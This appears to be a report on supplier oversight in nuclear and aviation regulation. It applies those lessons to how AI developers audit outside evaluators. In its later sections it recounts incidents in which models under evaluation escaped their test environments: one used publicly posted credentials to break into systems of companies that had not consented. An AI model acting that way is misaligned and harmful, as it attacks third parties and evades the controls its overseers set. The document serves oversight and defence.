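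The operator can survey the laboratory by periodically sending someone to examine its reference instruments, procedures, staff training and calculations of measurement uncertainty. But the laboratory may already hold ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for particular measurements, and in 2005 the NRC first let one utility rely on such accreditation instead. In 2015 it accepted an industry guideline that extended the approach to others and to testing laboratories. In 2020 it accepted a revision of the guideline for the newer edition of the standard.

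The accreditation replaces the survey only if the accrediting body belongs to the international arrangement under which such bodies recognise each other's work. The laboratory's published scope must also cover the measurement the operator needs, including its range and uncertainty. Suppose the gauge reads up to 200 bar and the operator needs a calibration uncertainty of no more than 0.1 bar. A laboratory accredited up to 250 bar with an uncertainty of 0.04 bar qualifies, but one accredited only up to 100 bar does not, because nobody has assessed it for the upper half of the gauge's range.

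The purchase order must require the laboratory to work within its accredited programme and scope. The laboratory must identify the standards it used and tell the operator of anything that harms its ability to keep its accreditation. If the gauge arrives out of tolerance, the laboratory must also report the readings it took before adjusting the gauge. The operator then checks that the certificate confirms these terms.

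The readings before adjustment matter because they can reveal errors in earlier measurements. Suppose the sensors must be accurate to within 1 bar, and the laboratory finds that the gauge was reading 0.8 bar too high. A sensor that appeared to be 1 bar high against that gauge, and so just acceptable, was really 1.8 bar high. If staff had used the gauge on 30 sensors since its last good calibration, the operator has to review all 30 results. If the laboratory had adjusted the gauge and certified it as accurate without reporting the earlier readings, the operator would not have known that those results needed review.

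None of this gives the laboratory an Appendix B programme, and the operator remains responsible for accepting its work. The concession covers only calibration and testing, so an engineering consultant could not use a 17025 certificate to avoid a survey of its design calculations.

### Reporting defects under Part 21

Part 21 requires a supplier of safety equipment or services to act on problems it discovers itself, without waiting for an audit. The supplier must evaluate whether a departure from requirements could create a substantial safety hazard, normally within 60 days of discovery. If it cannot finish in time, it must send the NRC an interim report within the same 60 days. Once it has confirmed a reportable defect, it has five working days to inform a director or responsible officer, who must notify the NRC within two days and follow up in writing within 30 days. A supplier that lacks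 the information to judge the hazard, for example because it doesn't know where its valves are installed, must tell its customers within five working days so that they can judge it.

If companies use all the time allowed, the NRC may not hear of a confirmed defect until more than two months after its discovery. But the duty to report is stronger than the timetable suggests, because it falls on individuals as well as the company. Directors and responsible officers who knowingly and consciously fail to notify the NRC face civil penalties.

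Under another provision of the Code of Federal Regulations, plant operators need not file a separate Part 21 report if they have evaluated a potential defect and reported it through the plant's ordinary event reports. Firms that supply commercial-grade items have no Part 21 duties for those items, according to the Code of Federal Regulations, and whoever dedicates the item takes on the reporting duty. The relay maker may therefore discover the weak spring alloy and have no duty to tell the NRC. Unless the contract obliges the relay maker to warn its customers, the dedicating entity could be responsible for reporting a defect that nobody has told it about.

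### The regulator's inspections, and a proposal to reduce them

The NRC also inspects suppliers itself, including some abroad. Its *10 CFR 50 Appendix B Notices of Nonconformance (NON) and Violation (NOV)* includes a 2013 inspection of IBF, an Italian firm that made reactor coolant piping for American plants, which led to a citation over procurement documents. Ten years later the NRC cited the fuel manufacturer Global Nuclear Fuel – Americas under the criterion on audits. Both firms had large, experienced customers, so customer approval does not prove that a supplier meets every criterion.

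The NRC may do less of this inspection in future. Its July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, sets out a voluntary alternative called Appendix T, with 11 quality criteria closer to those of other safety-critical industries. Operators would still have to assess and audit suppliers and pass requirements down to them, but the NRC would withdraw its own oversight of suppliers "when appropriate". Only plants that repeat an existing design without changing its safety equipment could use Appendix T, since the first plant would already have shown that the manufacturing methods work. Few tests of unreleased AI models could meet a similar condition.

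The agency's expert advisory committee, ACRS, went further than the agency in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). It judged Appendix T an adequate substitute and suggested considering it for new designs too, partly because a supplier might otherwise need two quality programmes for the same product. It also warned that, in the rulemaking as a whole, removing prescriptive requirements could introduce new safety vulnerabilities. Public comments closed on 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), and Appendix T does not appear to have become a final rule.

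### The falsified files at Le Creusot

The best-known failure of nuclear supplier control happened in France, under different rules but with many of the same tools. The Le Creusot forge, owned by the nuclear company Areva since 2006, made some of the largest steel parts in the country's reactors. In spring 2016 Areva told ASN, then the nuclear safety authority, that it had found irregularities in the manufacturing files of about 400 parts made since 1965. The files contained inconsistencies, changes and omissions in manufacturing parameters and test results. About 50 of the parts were thought to be in service in French reactors.

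The oldest irregularities had therefore escaped customers and inspectors for around half a century. Some discrepancies were minor, and later reviews found most of the 400 parts fit for service, so the irregularities don't show that every part was defective or that every file was deliberately falsified. But staff had marked certain files to set them apart, and these contained internal results that differed from what the forge sent its customers. An auditor who asked for the customer's file would have received a complete and consistent set of documents.

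This came to light through tests on steel, not a routine audit. In late 2014, tests on a forging like those in the new Flamanville reactor found too much carbon in part of the metal, which made it less tough than the rules required. ASN made the anomaly public in April 2015 and demanded a review of quality at the forge. ASN found the first review too limited and pressed Areva to go further back, which led to the marked files.

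In one case, the forge had not removed enough material from the end of the ingot for a steam-generator shell installed at Fessenheim 2, and Areva had not disclosed this departure from the approved process. ASN suspended the steam generator's certificate in July 2016, and the reactor stayed shut until spring 2018 while Areva and EDF, the plant's operator, tested comparable material and argued the safety case.

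Afterwards, inspectors from several foreign regulators, including the NRC, joined ASN in inspecting the forge. ASN ordered EDF to have the files for every reactor with Le Creusot parts reviewed by the end of 2018. The forge needed ASN's agreement to resume making parts for French reactors, which it received in January 2018 after changing its organisation and quality controls.

Criterion VII of Appendix B lets a buyer rely partly on the contractor's own evidence, which proved unreliable at Le Creusot. More frequent audits of the same files would probably have missed the problem again. An auditor is more likely to catch a false result by comparing the certificate with the test machine's original output, or by having an independent laboratory test a sample of the metal. Both take longer than reading a file, and the second may mean cutting up an expensive part. People inside the factory can know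 about a false result without any testing, and in 2018 ASN opened a channel where they could report suspected fraud directly.

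## How airlines and aircraft makers oversee contractors

Customers of the Le Creusot forge could judge it by little except its files and, eventually, tests on its steel. An airline has more evidence about its maintenance contractors, because its aircraft fly every day and poor work tends to cause delays, repeat faults and early failures. American rules, enforced by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), require airlines to watch for these problems as well as audit their contractors.

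### Who is responsible for the work

Under Part 121 of the US aviation regulations (eCFR, *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*), an airline that hires another firm to do its maintenance remains primarily responsible for the airworthiness of its aircraft. For regularly scheduled work, and for any work that could endanger a flight if done badly, the airline must also be "directly in charge". Its representative must be available to give instructions and make decisions, but doesn't have to watch every mechanic. The contractor has to follow the airline's maintenance manual, so a firm that services the same type of aircraft for three airlines may have to work in three slightly different ways.

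The airline also gives the FAA a list of its maintenance contractors, with the street address of each site and the type of work done there, and reports any changes by the end of the month. The FAA has explained that when a freelance mechanic signs under a repair station's certificate number, the station is the contractor and bears the responsibility. A mechanic the airline hires directly, but not as an employee, is a contractor himself.

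The FAA certifies each repair station for particular kinds of work, known as ratings. eCFR's *Repair Stations* (Part 145) lists one rating for turbine engines and another for radar equipment, and a limited rating may cover only a single model of instrument. A station may not work on anything outside its ratings, and it must turn down a job within them if it lacks the special equipment or technical data.

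Only authorised people at a certificated repair station may sign for a finished job. The station must keep rosters of these people, its inspectors and its supervisors, with a summary of each person's experience. It must update them within five business days when someone leaves or changes duties. In the United States, the person who signs must also hold an FAA mechanic's or repairman's certificate. The FAA approves the station's training programme, and the station keeps each employee's training records for at least two years.

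Airlines must designate the most safety-critical maintenance tasks for a separate inspection by someone other than the mechanic who did the work. The inspector must be authorised by name for that particular inspection. Only a supervisor in the inspection unit, or a manager responsible for both inspection and maintenance, can overrule the inspector's decision. A production manager who is behind schedule therefore can't approve work that the inspector has rejected.

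Suppose an airline sends a Boeing 737 to a repair station for a major check, and a mechanic finds a worn landing-gear part that needs new plating. The station wants to use a plating shop that has no FAA certificate. The FAA must have approved plating as a task the station may contract out, and the station must record the shop's name. The shop must follow a quality system equivalent to the station's. The station must remain in charge of the work, and it must test or inspect the returned part before someone on its roster can sign the release.

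The station sends the airline a copy of the release and keeps its own records for at least two years. The airline's records must describe the work and identify the outside person who did it and whoever approved it. For most jobs, though, the airline may discard the detailed records after a year, or sooner if someone repeats the work. An investigator who arrives 18 months after the work may have to depend on the station's records.

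### The Continuing Analysis and Surveillance System

Since 1964, the FAA has required airlines to check continuously whether their maintenance programmes are working, including any part that a contractor carries out. This is called a Continuing Analysis and Surveillance System (CASS). FAA's *Developing and Implementing an Air Carrier Continuing Analysis and Surveillance System* (2010) divides it into surveillance, analysis, corrective action and follow-up. Surveillance draws on audits and operating data.

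The airline's auditors check whether maintenance follows its manual, mainly by watching work in progress. Checklists keep the audits consistent, but auditors should be free to pursue anything else that looks wrong. The airline sets the interval between audits according to risk. In the FAA's example of an airline with 250 jets, the airline audits some areas on site every six months, others every five years, and a few never. The airline checks some vendors through documents, questionnaires and telephone calls, and follows up if the answers raise concerns. But if a contractor will do essential maintenance, the FAA recommends an on-site audit before the airline adds it to its list.

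The airline uses operating data to judge whether the maintenance is producing reliable aircraft. It tracks pilots' fault reports, delays, parts that fail soon after repair, and faults that return within 10 or 15 days. It also uses teardown reports, which describe what a workshop found when it took a component apart. The FAA advises airlines to separate faults that mechanics find during scheduled checks from those that appear while an aircraft is carrying passengers. Mechanics are supposed to find faults during a check, but a fault that grounds a full aircraft suggests that scheduled maintenance missed something.

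When analysts find a problem through an audit or in the data, they look for its underlying cause. In one of the FAA's examples, a mechanic made a mistake because he wasn't competent to do the job. The training department hadn't noticed that he needed training, because its process for identifying training needs was weak. Nobody had noticed that weakness either, because the department had lost two experienced analysts and hadn't replaced them. If the airline had disciplined the mechanic and done nothing else, someone else would probably have made the same mistake.

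The technical staff then design the correction, since they know the work best. The auditors review the proposal but don't write it, so that they aren't judging their own idea when they later audit the result. The plan specifies who will make the correction, by what date, and how the airline will check whether it worked. The airline may follow up with another audit or by tracking the relevant failure rate for several months. If the same problem keeps returning, the airline has to reconsider its explanation of the cause.

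The FAA also warns airlines not to assume that CASS is working just because their aircraft are airworthy. The aircraft may be airworthy because of the "extraordinary diligence or memory of a few individuals". The airline could then have problems when those people retire, even if its procedures stay the same.

### What operating data reveal between audits

Suppose an airline sends its hydraulic pumps to a repair station that it audits every two years. Normally, 5% of the pumps fail within 60 days of going back into service. Two months after a clean audit, the station switches to a cheaper seal. Over the next three months it returns 60 pumps. The airline would expect about three to fail early, but nine do. If the true failure rate were still 5%, nine or more failures would occur in only about 0.3% of such batches. The airline can start asking questions long before the next audit.

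An earlier audit might not have helped. If the station's manual allows the cheaper seal and the mechanics fit it as instructed, an auditor who compares their work with the manual will find nothing wrong. Operating data can show that a procedure is bad even when everyone follows it.

The data don't prove that the seal is to blame. An airline that tracks 300 types of part would see about one such jump every three months by chance, if the odds were the same for each type. The airline might also have moved the pumps to aircraft that fly more often. The FAA therefore cautions against relying completely on automatic alerts. A teardown of the failed pumps would show whether the seals had worn out.

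This half of CASS needs enough failures to form a pattern, so it works well for parts that fail often, such as pumps, but poorly for rare, severe errors. If a mechanic leaves the bolts out of one panel, the data may show no warning before the panel comes off. The airline depends on inspection at the time of the work to catch such errors.

The closest equivalent to these data in AI testing may be the network traffic leaving a test environment, which can reveal an open connection like Irregular's long before the next audit.

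### How manufacturers control their suppliers

Aircraft makers follow aviation rules called Part 21, which are unrelated to the nuclear defect-reporting rules of the same name. The FAA must approve a manufacturer's quality system before the manufacturer can mass-produce an aircraft. As part of that system, the manufacturer must make sure that everything its suppliers provide, including services, meets its requirements. Suppliers must also have a way to tell the manufacturer about parts they shipped and later found to be faulty.

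Part 21 counts firms at every level of the supply chain as suppliers. If an aircraft maker buys a landing-gear leg from one company, which sends it to another for heat treatment, the aircraft maker must ensure that the finished leg conforms to the approved design. It can delegate inspections to the landing-gear company, but the FAA can still hold the aircraft maker responsible if the leg doesn't conform. The FAA may also inspect the work at the suppliers' sites.

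Heat treatment is a special process, meaning that its result is hard to verify by inspecting the finished part. Two steel landing gear legs can look and measure the same, although one spent too little time in the furnace and will crack years early. A buyer could cut a leg open to check, but then couldn't use it. Auditors therefore examine the process, including the furnace temperatures, the instruments that measure them and the training of the operators.

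Since 1990, large aerospace companies have pooled many of these audits through Nadcap, an accreditation programme run by the non-profit Performance Review Institute. It covers processes such as heat treatment, welding, plating and non-destructive testing. A specialist in the process visits the supplier, works through a detailed technical checklist and follows actual jobs through the shop. A heat-treatment specialist is more likely than a general quality auditor to notice that a furnace with a calibration sticker has its temperature sensor in the wrong place. Representatives of the customer companies then review the findings and the supplier's corrections before granting accreditation. Audits are usually annual at first, but suppliers with good records can earn longer intervals.

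Airlines audit their parts and maintenance suppliers through a cooperative, C.A.S.E., much as American utilities audit nuclear suppliers through theirs. The FAA lets an airline use these audits to meet some of its CASS obligations if the airline's operating authorisation allows it. But the FAA says a C.A.S.E. audit would probably not be enough where the work depends on the details of one airline's programme, such as a tighter brake wear limit than other airlines use.

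AI developers could also share some checks and do others themselves. For example, a shared audit could cover how a testing firm protects its access keys, and each developer could check the network settings for its own exercises.

### ValuJet 592 and the missing safety caps

On 11 May 1996, a ValuJet DC-9 caught fire soon after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The fire began in a cargo hold that contained boxes of chemical oxygen generators. These canisters make oxygen for passengers' emergency masks through a reaction that also produces intense heat. SabreTech, a certificated repair station in Miami, had removed the generators from other aircraft it was preparing for ValuJet.

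ValuJet's work card required the mechanics to put a safety cap on each unspent generator to prevent it from going off by accident. SabreTech had no caps, but its mechanics signed the card anyway. The generators later went into cardboard boxes, with paperwork that described the generators as empty. ValuJet's ground staff accepted the boxes, although the airline was not authorised to carry hazardous materials.

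ValuJet had several chances to prevent this. Its work card contained the right instruction, it had representatives at SabreTech's site, and the rule that made it responsible for contracted maintenance was more than 30 years old. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents, concluded in 1997 that one cause of the crash was ValuJet's failure to properly oversee its contract maintenance, including training and the handling of hazardous materials. The NTSB also blamed SabreTech for how it prepared and labelled the generators, and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of hold.

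The signed work card was poor evidence that the mechanics had fitted the caps. Anyone who had looked at a few of the generators, or asked the storeroom how many caps it had issued, would probably have discovered that the caps were missing. Operating data would not have shown this, because the old generators were not going back into service.

ValuJet stopped flying for more than three months that summer. The government banned carrying the generators as cargo on passenger aircraft, and in 1998 the FAA gave airlines three years to install smoke detection and fire suppression in the affected cargo holds.

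Better oversight of contractors took longer. In 2005 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported on airlines' use of repair firms without FAA certificates. The FAA (2013) summarised the inspector general's main concerns, which included whether these firms were qualified for the work they received, whether on-call mechanics had enough training, and whether the airlines and the FAA were supervising them adequately. Congress went on to require airlines to be directly in charge of important contracted work, and the FAA put that requirement into its rules in 2015, 19 years after the crash.

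### The Alaska Airlines door plug and the missing record

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282, an almost new Boeing 737-9, as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The aircraft landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. The panel, known as a door plug, filled an opening that some airlines use for an emergency exit. Four bolts should have kept it from moving upwards, but they were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, according to NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). The plug had gradually moved upwards by fractions of an inch over earlier flights, and a routine preflight inspection could not have detected this.

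Boeing's staff had opened the plug at the factory so that workers could redo some nearby rivets, which were already in place when the fuselage arrived from its supplier, Spirit AeroSystems. Boeing required a removal record whenever anyone disturbed an installation that inspectors had accepted. The record should have listed the parts removed and the inspections needed after staff put them back. Because nobody created one, the plug wasn't inspected after workers closed it.

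Boeing's rules also allowed only specific technicians to open or close these plugs, but none of them was at work when someone closed this one, according to NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*. Seventeen months after the accident, investigators still didn't know who had reinstalled it, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Installing even one of the four bolts could have prevented the blowout.

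An auditor who checked a sample of removal records for errors could not have found this problem, because the record that mattered did not exist. A better audit would start with the rivet repair, ask what workers had to open to reach the rivets, and then look for the matching removal record. Anthropic's first search for break-ins had a similar weakness, since it could find incidents only in the batches of transcripts it covered.

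The missing record was part of a recurring problem. The NTSB found that staff had struggled for at least ten years to follow Boeing's instructions for removing parts. The instructions were hard to use, and on-the-job training did not adequately prepare workers to create the records. Long before the bolts were left out, Boeing had tried to correct the problem and the FAA had accepted its corrections, but they did not work. The FAA's audit planning and record systems were not good enough to reveal that the same fault kept recurring.

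The FAA grounded similar aircraft the day after the accident and later limited Boeing's production of the 737 MAX. In 2025 the NTSB made 11 new recommendations to the FAA and eight to Boeing. According to Flying's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Failure*, the main ones for Boeing were to redesign the plug, retrofit aircraft already in service, and improve how it trains workers to remove parts and tracks those removals. The NTSB recommended, among other things, that the FAA strengthen its surveillance of manufacturing.

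## Setting risk tiers, authorisation and contract terms

A developer can audit only the suppliers it knows about, so the procedure begins with a list of them. No single department is likely to have a complete one. The accounts team knows whom the company pays, but some evaluators decline payment. The security team knows who holds an account or an access key for an unreleased model, but a translator who works from a spreadsheet needs neither. The safety team knows whose results it has relied on, but may never have heard of the agency that supplied the workers. Someone has to compare the three teams' lists and find out why a name on one is missing from another.

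Subcontractors may be missing from all three, so the developer asks each supplier who else works on the job, including freelancers and the company that hosts its test servers. The developer should list each site separately, as US airlines do when they report their maintenance contractors. Irregular has offices in Israel and the United States, according to Semafor, and an auditor who visits one may learn little about how the other sets up a network.

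### Grading three suppliers

The developer then grades each supplier on its access to the model, any reduction in the model's safeguards, its ability to reach live systems, the number of people with access, and how much a safety decision depends on its work. In the invented example below, 1 is the lowest grade and 3 the highest. The feedback vendor's workers pick the better of two draft answers. The vendor has also hired a translation firm to put 400 dangerous requests into eight languages, so the developer can test whether the model refuses them.

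| | Cyber evaluator | Feedback vendor | Translation subcontractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | 3 (queries an unreleased model) | 2 (sees draft answers on a web page) | 1 (none) |
| Reduced safeguards | 3 (cyber filters off) | 1 (none) | 1 (none) |
| Live systems | 3 (only network settings keep the model off the internet) | 1 (no route) | 1 (no route) |
| People with access | 2 (12) | 3 (4,000) | 1 (6) |
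| Weight in a safety decision | 3 (the release depends on its result) | 2 (other tests would catch many errors) | 3 (no other evidence for these languages) |
| Total | 14 | 9 | 7 |

Suppose the developer visits a supplier before work starts and every year afterwards if its grades total 12 or more, visits every two years if they total 8 to 11, and otherwise relies on documents. A grade of 3 for any danger also triggers a check on that danger, whatever the total.

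The cyber evaluator therefore gets a full audit before its first test and another each year. The audit team includes a network engineer, because the worst likely outcome is a model that reaches somebody else's computers. Network settings can change overnight, so the developer also asks for proof of the current settings before every evaluation.

The feedback vendor gets a visit every two years, and its score of 3 for people triggers a quarterly check of accounts. Suppose that 80 of the 4,000 accounts, or 2%, belong to people who have left. If the developer picks 150 accounts at random and asks the vendor to match each one to a current worker, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 80. The developer needs other checks to establish whether the current workers are suitable.

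The translation firm needs more than the questionnaire that its total alone would call for. If a translator softens a request for bomb-making instructions into a question about the history of explosives, the model can answer harmlessly and so looks safer than it is. A visit to the firm's office wouldn't reveal this, but a second translator probably would by putting a sample of the requests back into English without seeing the originals.

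The cut-offs are arbitrary. A developer could reasonably choose others, but it should do so before it grades anyone, or staff could adjust them to spare a supplier they would rather not disturb. The grades also go out of date. If the feedback vendor's workers start testing an agent that can browse the web, the vendor's grade for live systems rises from 1 to 3. The vendor then needs a network check at once, although its new total of 11 leaves it on a two-year cycle. A stronger model can raise a grade even when the supplier has changed nothing, as AISI discovered after it left internet access on for Mythos 5.

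### What an authorisation record contains

Every supplier, whatever its tier, needs an authorisation record before it gets any access. For the cyber evaluator, the record might permit seven named engineers to query one checkpoint from 3 to 14 March, to test whether the checkpoint can break into a simulated office network. It would list the addresses of the simulated servers, rule out internet access, specify that the cyber filters are off and the biology filters on, and name the person who approved the access. When filters are off, adding a second approver from outside the team that wants the result seems worth the delay.

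An auditor compares the authorisation record with the access logs. If the record names seven engineers but eight accounts queried the model, somebody lacked permission. An access key that still works after the authorisation expires is a fault even if nobody used it. If the developer switches to a more capable checkpoint halfway through the evaluation, the old approval shouldn't carry over. Permission to measure the model's hacking ability doesn't allow the evaluation firm to use the model to improve its own hacking tools.

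Approval must also come before access. Anthropic's published contract for individual consultants has a clause covering people who started work and received information before the contract took effect. Such a clause can settle after the fact who owns the work and what is confidential, but it isn't evidence that anyone approved the access at the time, so the auditor still has to ask for an earlier record of approval.

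### Systems that belong to somebody else

In an ordinary penetration test, a company hires people to attack its own computers. An SC Media column on AI testing contracts lists what the two sides usually agree on, including the targets, the excluded systems, the credentials, the conditions for stopping, and what the testers do if they come across live data. The client can consent to the attack because it owns the targets. A developer that hires a cyber evaluator owns the model that carries out the attack, so it can let the firm run the model, but it can consent to attacks only on its own servers.

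Permission to attack the simulated office comes from the evaluator, which runs the servers, and perhaps also from the cloud company that hosts them. For any other system, it has to come from the owner. The authorisation record needs a line for each system, with the owner's name and evidence of consent. Any system not listed is off limits. A publicly available password is not consent. Gemini used credentials from public repositories to get into the systems of two companies that hadn't given permission. If a test needs software from the internet, the evaluator can copy it to a server inside the environment beforehand.

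People can confuse permission to access a system with an agreement about who pays for any harm. Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024), which sets general terms for suppliers of services, requires the contractor to cover outsiders' claims that arise from the contractor's negligence, except to the extent that they arise from following Anthropic's written instructions. If a written specification had called for an internet connection, an evaluator on these terms could argue that the exception applied. Either way, the owner of the hacked website would not have given permission for the access.

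### Levels of access for evaluators

How much access an evaluator should get is unsettled. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't explain what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to make the requirement concrete.

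At the lowest level, AL1, evaluators send the model queries and read its answers and chain of thought. They can also use early checkpoints and helpful-only versions, and switch filters on and off. AL2 adds the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. AL3 adds access to the model's internal workings, including its activations (the values it computes while producing an answer), and to the developer's full internal test reports. Evaluators would get at least 20 business days at the first two levels and longer at the third. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues judged that developers could clearly provide AL2, but knew of no outside evaluator that had tried AL3's internal access on a closed model.

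Charnock and colleagues name some safeguards for the two deeper levels of access, and their general advice suggests others for the lowest. At AL1, the main danger is misuse, such as a malicious employee asking a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack. The developer would want screened, named users, accounts that expire automatically, and a log of what each person did. At AL2, token probabilities can reveal the model's size and architecture, and the evaluator's training data and methods for getting past filters would be dangerous if they leaked. Charnock and colleagues think existing safeguards can probably contain these risks, including non-disclosure agreements, divided duties, and access through a software interface or a sealed-off computing environment. The evaluator also needs secure storage. At AL3, someone might be able to reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights,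 the learned numbers that make it work. They suggest either keeping the model on the developer's servers and giving evaluators access through an interface, or having evaluators work on site.

These levels measure depth of access, so they can't replace the risk grades. AL1 already includes a model with its filters off. That and an open network were apparently all that the 2026 break-ins required. A developer that set its audits by access level alone could have put Irregular in the lowest tier.

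Anthropic is developing a different kind of tier, based mainly on how much evaluators learn about the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three. Evaluators in the first carry out narrow investigations, and those in the second receive more information. In the third, so far used by METR, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. The tiers also determine how freely evaluators can publish. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems.

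Using the developer's hardware helps a small non-profit because the developer can apply its own security controls, so the non-profit doesn't have to build equivalent ones. The developer also sees in detail what its evaluators are doing, which they may not welcome.

### Inspection rights and subcontractors

A developer needs a contractual right to check any of this. Anthropic's services agreement requires contractors to keep complete and accurate records, and lets Anthropic examine what they deliver at any time. It doesn't expressly let Anthropic visit a contractor's premises or test its network. An auditor relying on these terms could read an evaluator's report but might need the evaluator's permission to see its servers. An evaluation contract should also grant access to the environment, the relevant staff and the original logs.

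The agreement is stronger on subcontractors. A contractor needs Anthropic's written consent to use one and remains liable for everything the subcontractor does. This gives the developer a list of names, but approval takes time, and an evaluator with 48 to 72 hours to test a model can't wait a week for permission to bring in a freelancer. The two sides could approve a pool of people in advance and keep the slower process for anyone else.

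Liability doesn't ensure that the subcontractor knows the rules. The developer has no contract with the translation firm in the example, so the feedback vendor's contract has to pass the duties on. Anthropic's agreement does this explicitly for confidentiality. Deadlines for reporting incidents can also add up. If the translation firm has 48 hours to tell the vendor, and the vendor then has 48 hours to tell the developer, the developer may not find out for four days. The developer can avoid this by making the vendor's deadline run from when anyone in the chain discovers the problem.

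Some requirements are too burdensome to apply unchanged to small contractors. Contractors that handle Anthropic's protected information must have an outside firm test their security at least once a year. A six-person translation firm might spend more on that test than it earns from the job. If the developer gives the translators a locked-down workspace on its own system, they no longer need to store the requests themselves, and the developer can drop some of the requirements.

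### Settings, stops and restarts

The contract should include a dated document, signed by both sides, that lists the test environment's settings. That would have dealt with the misunderstanding over internet access at Irregular. Anthropic's post-incident practices for cyber testers are a starting point. Under them, the environment's only outside connection is to the model, the access keys stay outside the environment, and someone verifies the configuration before each evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted scope.

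Signed settings are slower to change, but an engineer who finds a broken server at midnight may need to alter the network before morning. The contract should name someone on each side who can approve such a change at any hour. Otherwise, the engineer will be tempted to make the change first and get approval later.

Stopping a single run causes little disruption. Anthropic asks its partners to use a monitor that ends the exercise and alerts a person when a model goes out of scope. Stopping every run in an environment is a harder decision, and either side should be able to make it without the other's consent. The services agreement gives Anthropic less precise options. Anthropic can terminate the contract, which requires the contractor to stop at once, or suspend the contractor's access to protected information if the contractor breaks the privacy and security terms. The agreement has no procedure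 for pausing the work and resuming it later.

The agreement also gives a contractor some reason not to report its own mistakes. A contractor usually has 30 days to fix a serious breach, but Anthropic can end the contract immediately over a breach of the security terms, so an evaluator that reports one could lose an important customer the same day. Evaluators also have a reason not to pause when time is tight, because a 24-hour pause uses up half of a 48-hour slot. If a developer wants evaluators to stop when they are unsure, it should extend the deadline and pay for the lost time.

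The parties should also set conditions for a restart, preferably before there is pressure to resume work. These should establish what failed, which other environments share the fault, what evidence shows that the repair works, and who may approve the restart. Anthropic did something similar in spring 2026, when it froze changes to its own training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks, and reinstated the flagged ones only after repairs. But some flawed environments had stayed in use too long because reviewers dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms. A restart clause should therefore require a written reason for each warning that someone overrules.

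When Anthropic let outside cyber evaluations resume, it didn't explain how it had checked that each partner was following its new practices. For a supplier with a total of 14, an auditor should ask for test results as well as the supplier's promise to follow the practices.

### Incident notice and the other customers

Under the services agreement, a contractor must report a security incident within 48 hours of discovering it, even if it doesn't yet know how serious the incident is. AISI took six days to tell OpenAI about its July incident, so it would have missed that deadline. But because the 48 hours start only at discovery, the clause wouldn't have required a report during the months when nobody had noticed the break-ins at Irregular.

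The agreement also doesn't define "security incident", and the details it requires concern the information Anthropic has entrusted to the contractor. If a model attacked a stranger's website without exposing any of that information, the contractor could argue that it had nothing to report. An evaluation contract should expressly require the contractor to report any contact with an outside system and any failure of isolation, even if the model didn't exploit it.

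When a test reveals a fault in a configuration or shared service, SC Media proposes that the evaluator should have to warn every customer whose runs passed through it, even if the test was for another customer. The notice would identify the affected runs and dates, the control that failed, any outside network activity, and the evidence still missing. Customers could also require the evaluator to trace their past runs. Suppose the evaluator has done 1,900 runs for one developer, and 310 of them used the faulty setup. Good run records would let it send the developer a list of those 310, whereas someone might otherwise have to go through all 1,900.

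Anthropic's agreement treats whatever a contractor delivers to it as Anthropic's confidential information, and a rival's agreement probably does much the same. An evaluator that finds a fault in Anthropic's results may therefore hesitate to describe it to OpenAI. The contracts could allow the evaluator to share facts about its own equipment, such as the faulty setting and the dates, while protecting each customer's name, model and transcripts. With so few developers in the market, a customer might still guess whose test exposed the fault, but that risk seems small compared with the benefit of learning that its own model had an open connection. Irregular has called for companies to agree in advance on how to share evidence such as transcripts.

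Customers can't rely on an evaluator's public statements to learn whether an incident affected them. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Irregular had declined to say whether there were incidents beyond those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and that its August post gave no total. Google's case became public a month later. Irregular had reportedly told the affected developers privately, but a customer that heard nothing couldn't tell whether it was unaffected or Irregular hadn't checked its runs.

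Tracing past runs also depends on how long the evaluator keeps its records. The services agreement requires logs of access to protected information to be kept for at least 90 days. The January break-in went unnoticed for about twice that long, so a firm that kept its network logs for only 90 days would have had no logs from the time of the break-in. The agreement also requires contractors to return and destroy Anthropic's material when the contract ends. After a short evaluation, the transcripts could therefore be gone from the evaluator's files before anyone suspects a fault.

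Keeping everything for years is also risky, because transcripts from a helpful-only model may contain working attack code or biological instructions. The evaluator could hand the transcripts to the developer and keep only the network logs and an index of runs, settings and dates. An auditor would then have to consult both companies, but neither could secretly alter the whole record on its own.

### What an inspector should not see

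An evaluator has good reason to resist a broad right of inspection. If one developer's auditors inspect a shared environment, they may see a competitor's unreleased model, or at least learn when its testing began. Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators could inadvertently pass knowledge from one developer to another, and inspections by customers would create a second way for that to happen.

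The evaluator's methods need protection as well. A developer that sees the test tasks could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores would mean less. But an auditor has to see the tasks to check them, for example to find out whether a fictional company name is already in use. An independent inspector, bound to secrecy, could review the tasks and tell each developer only whether the tasks passed.

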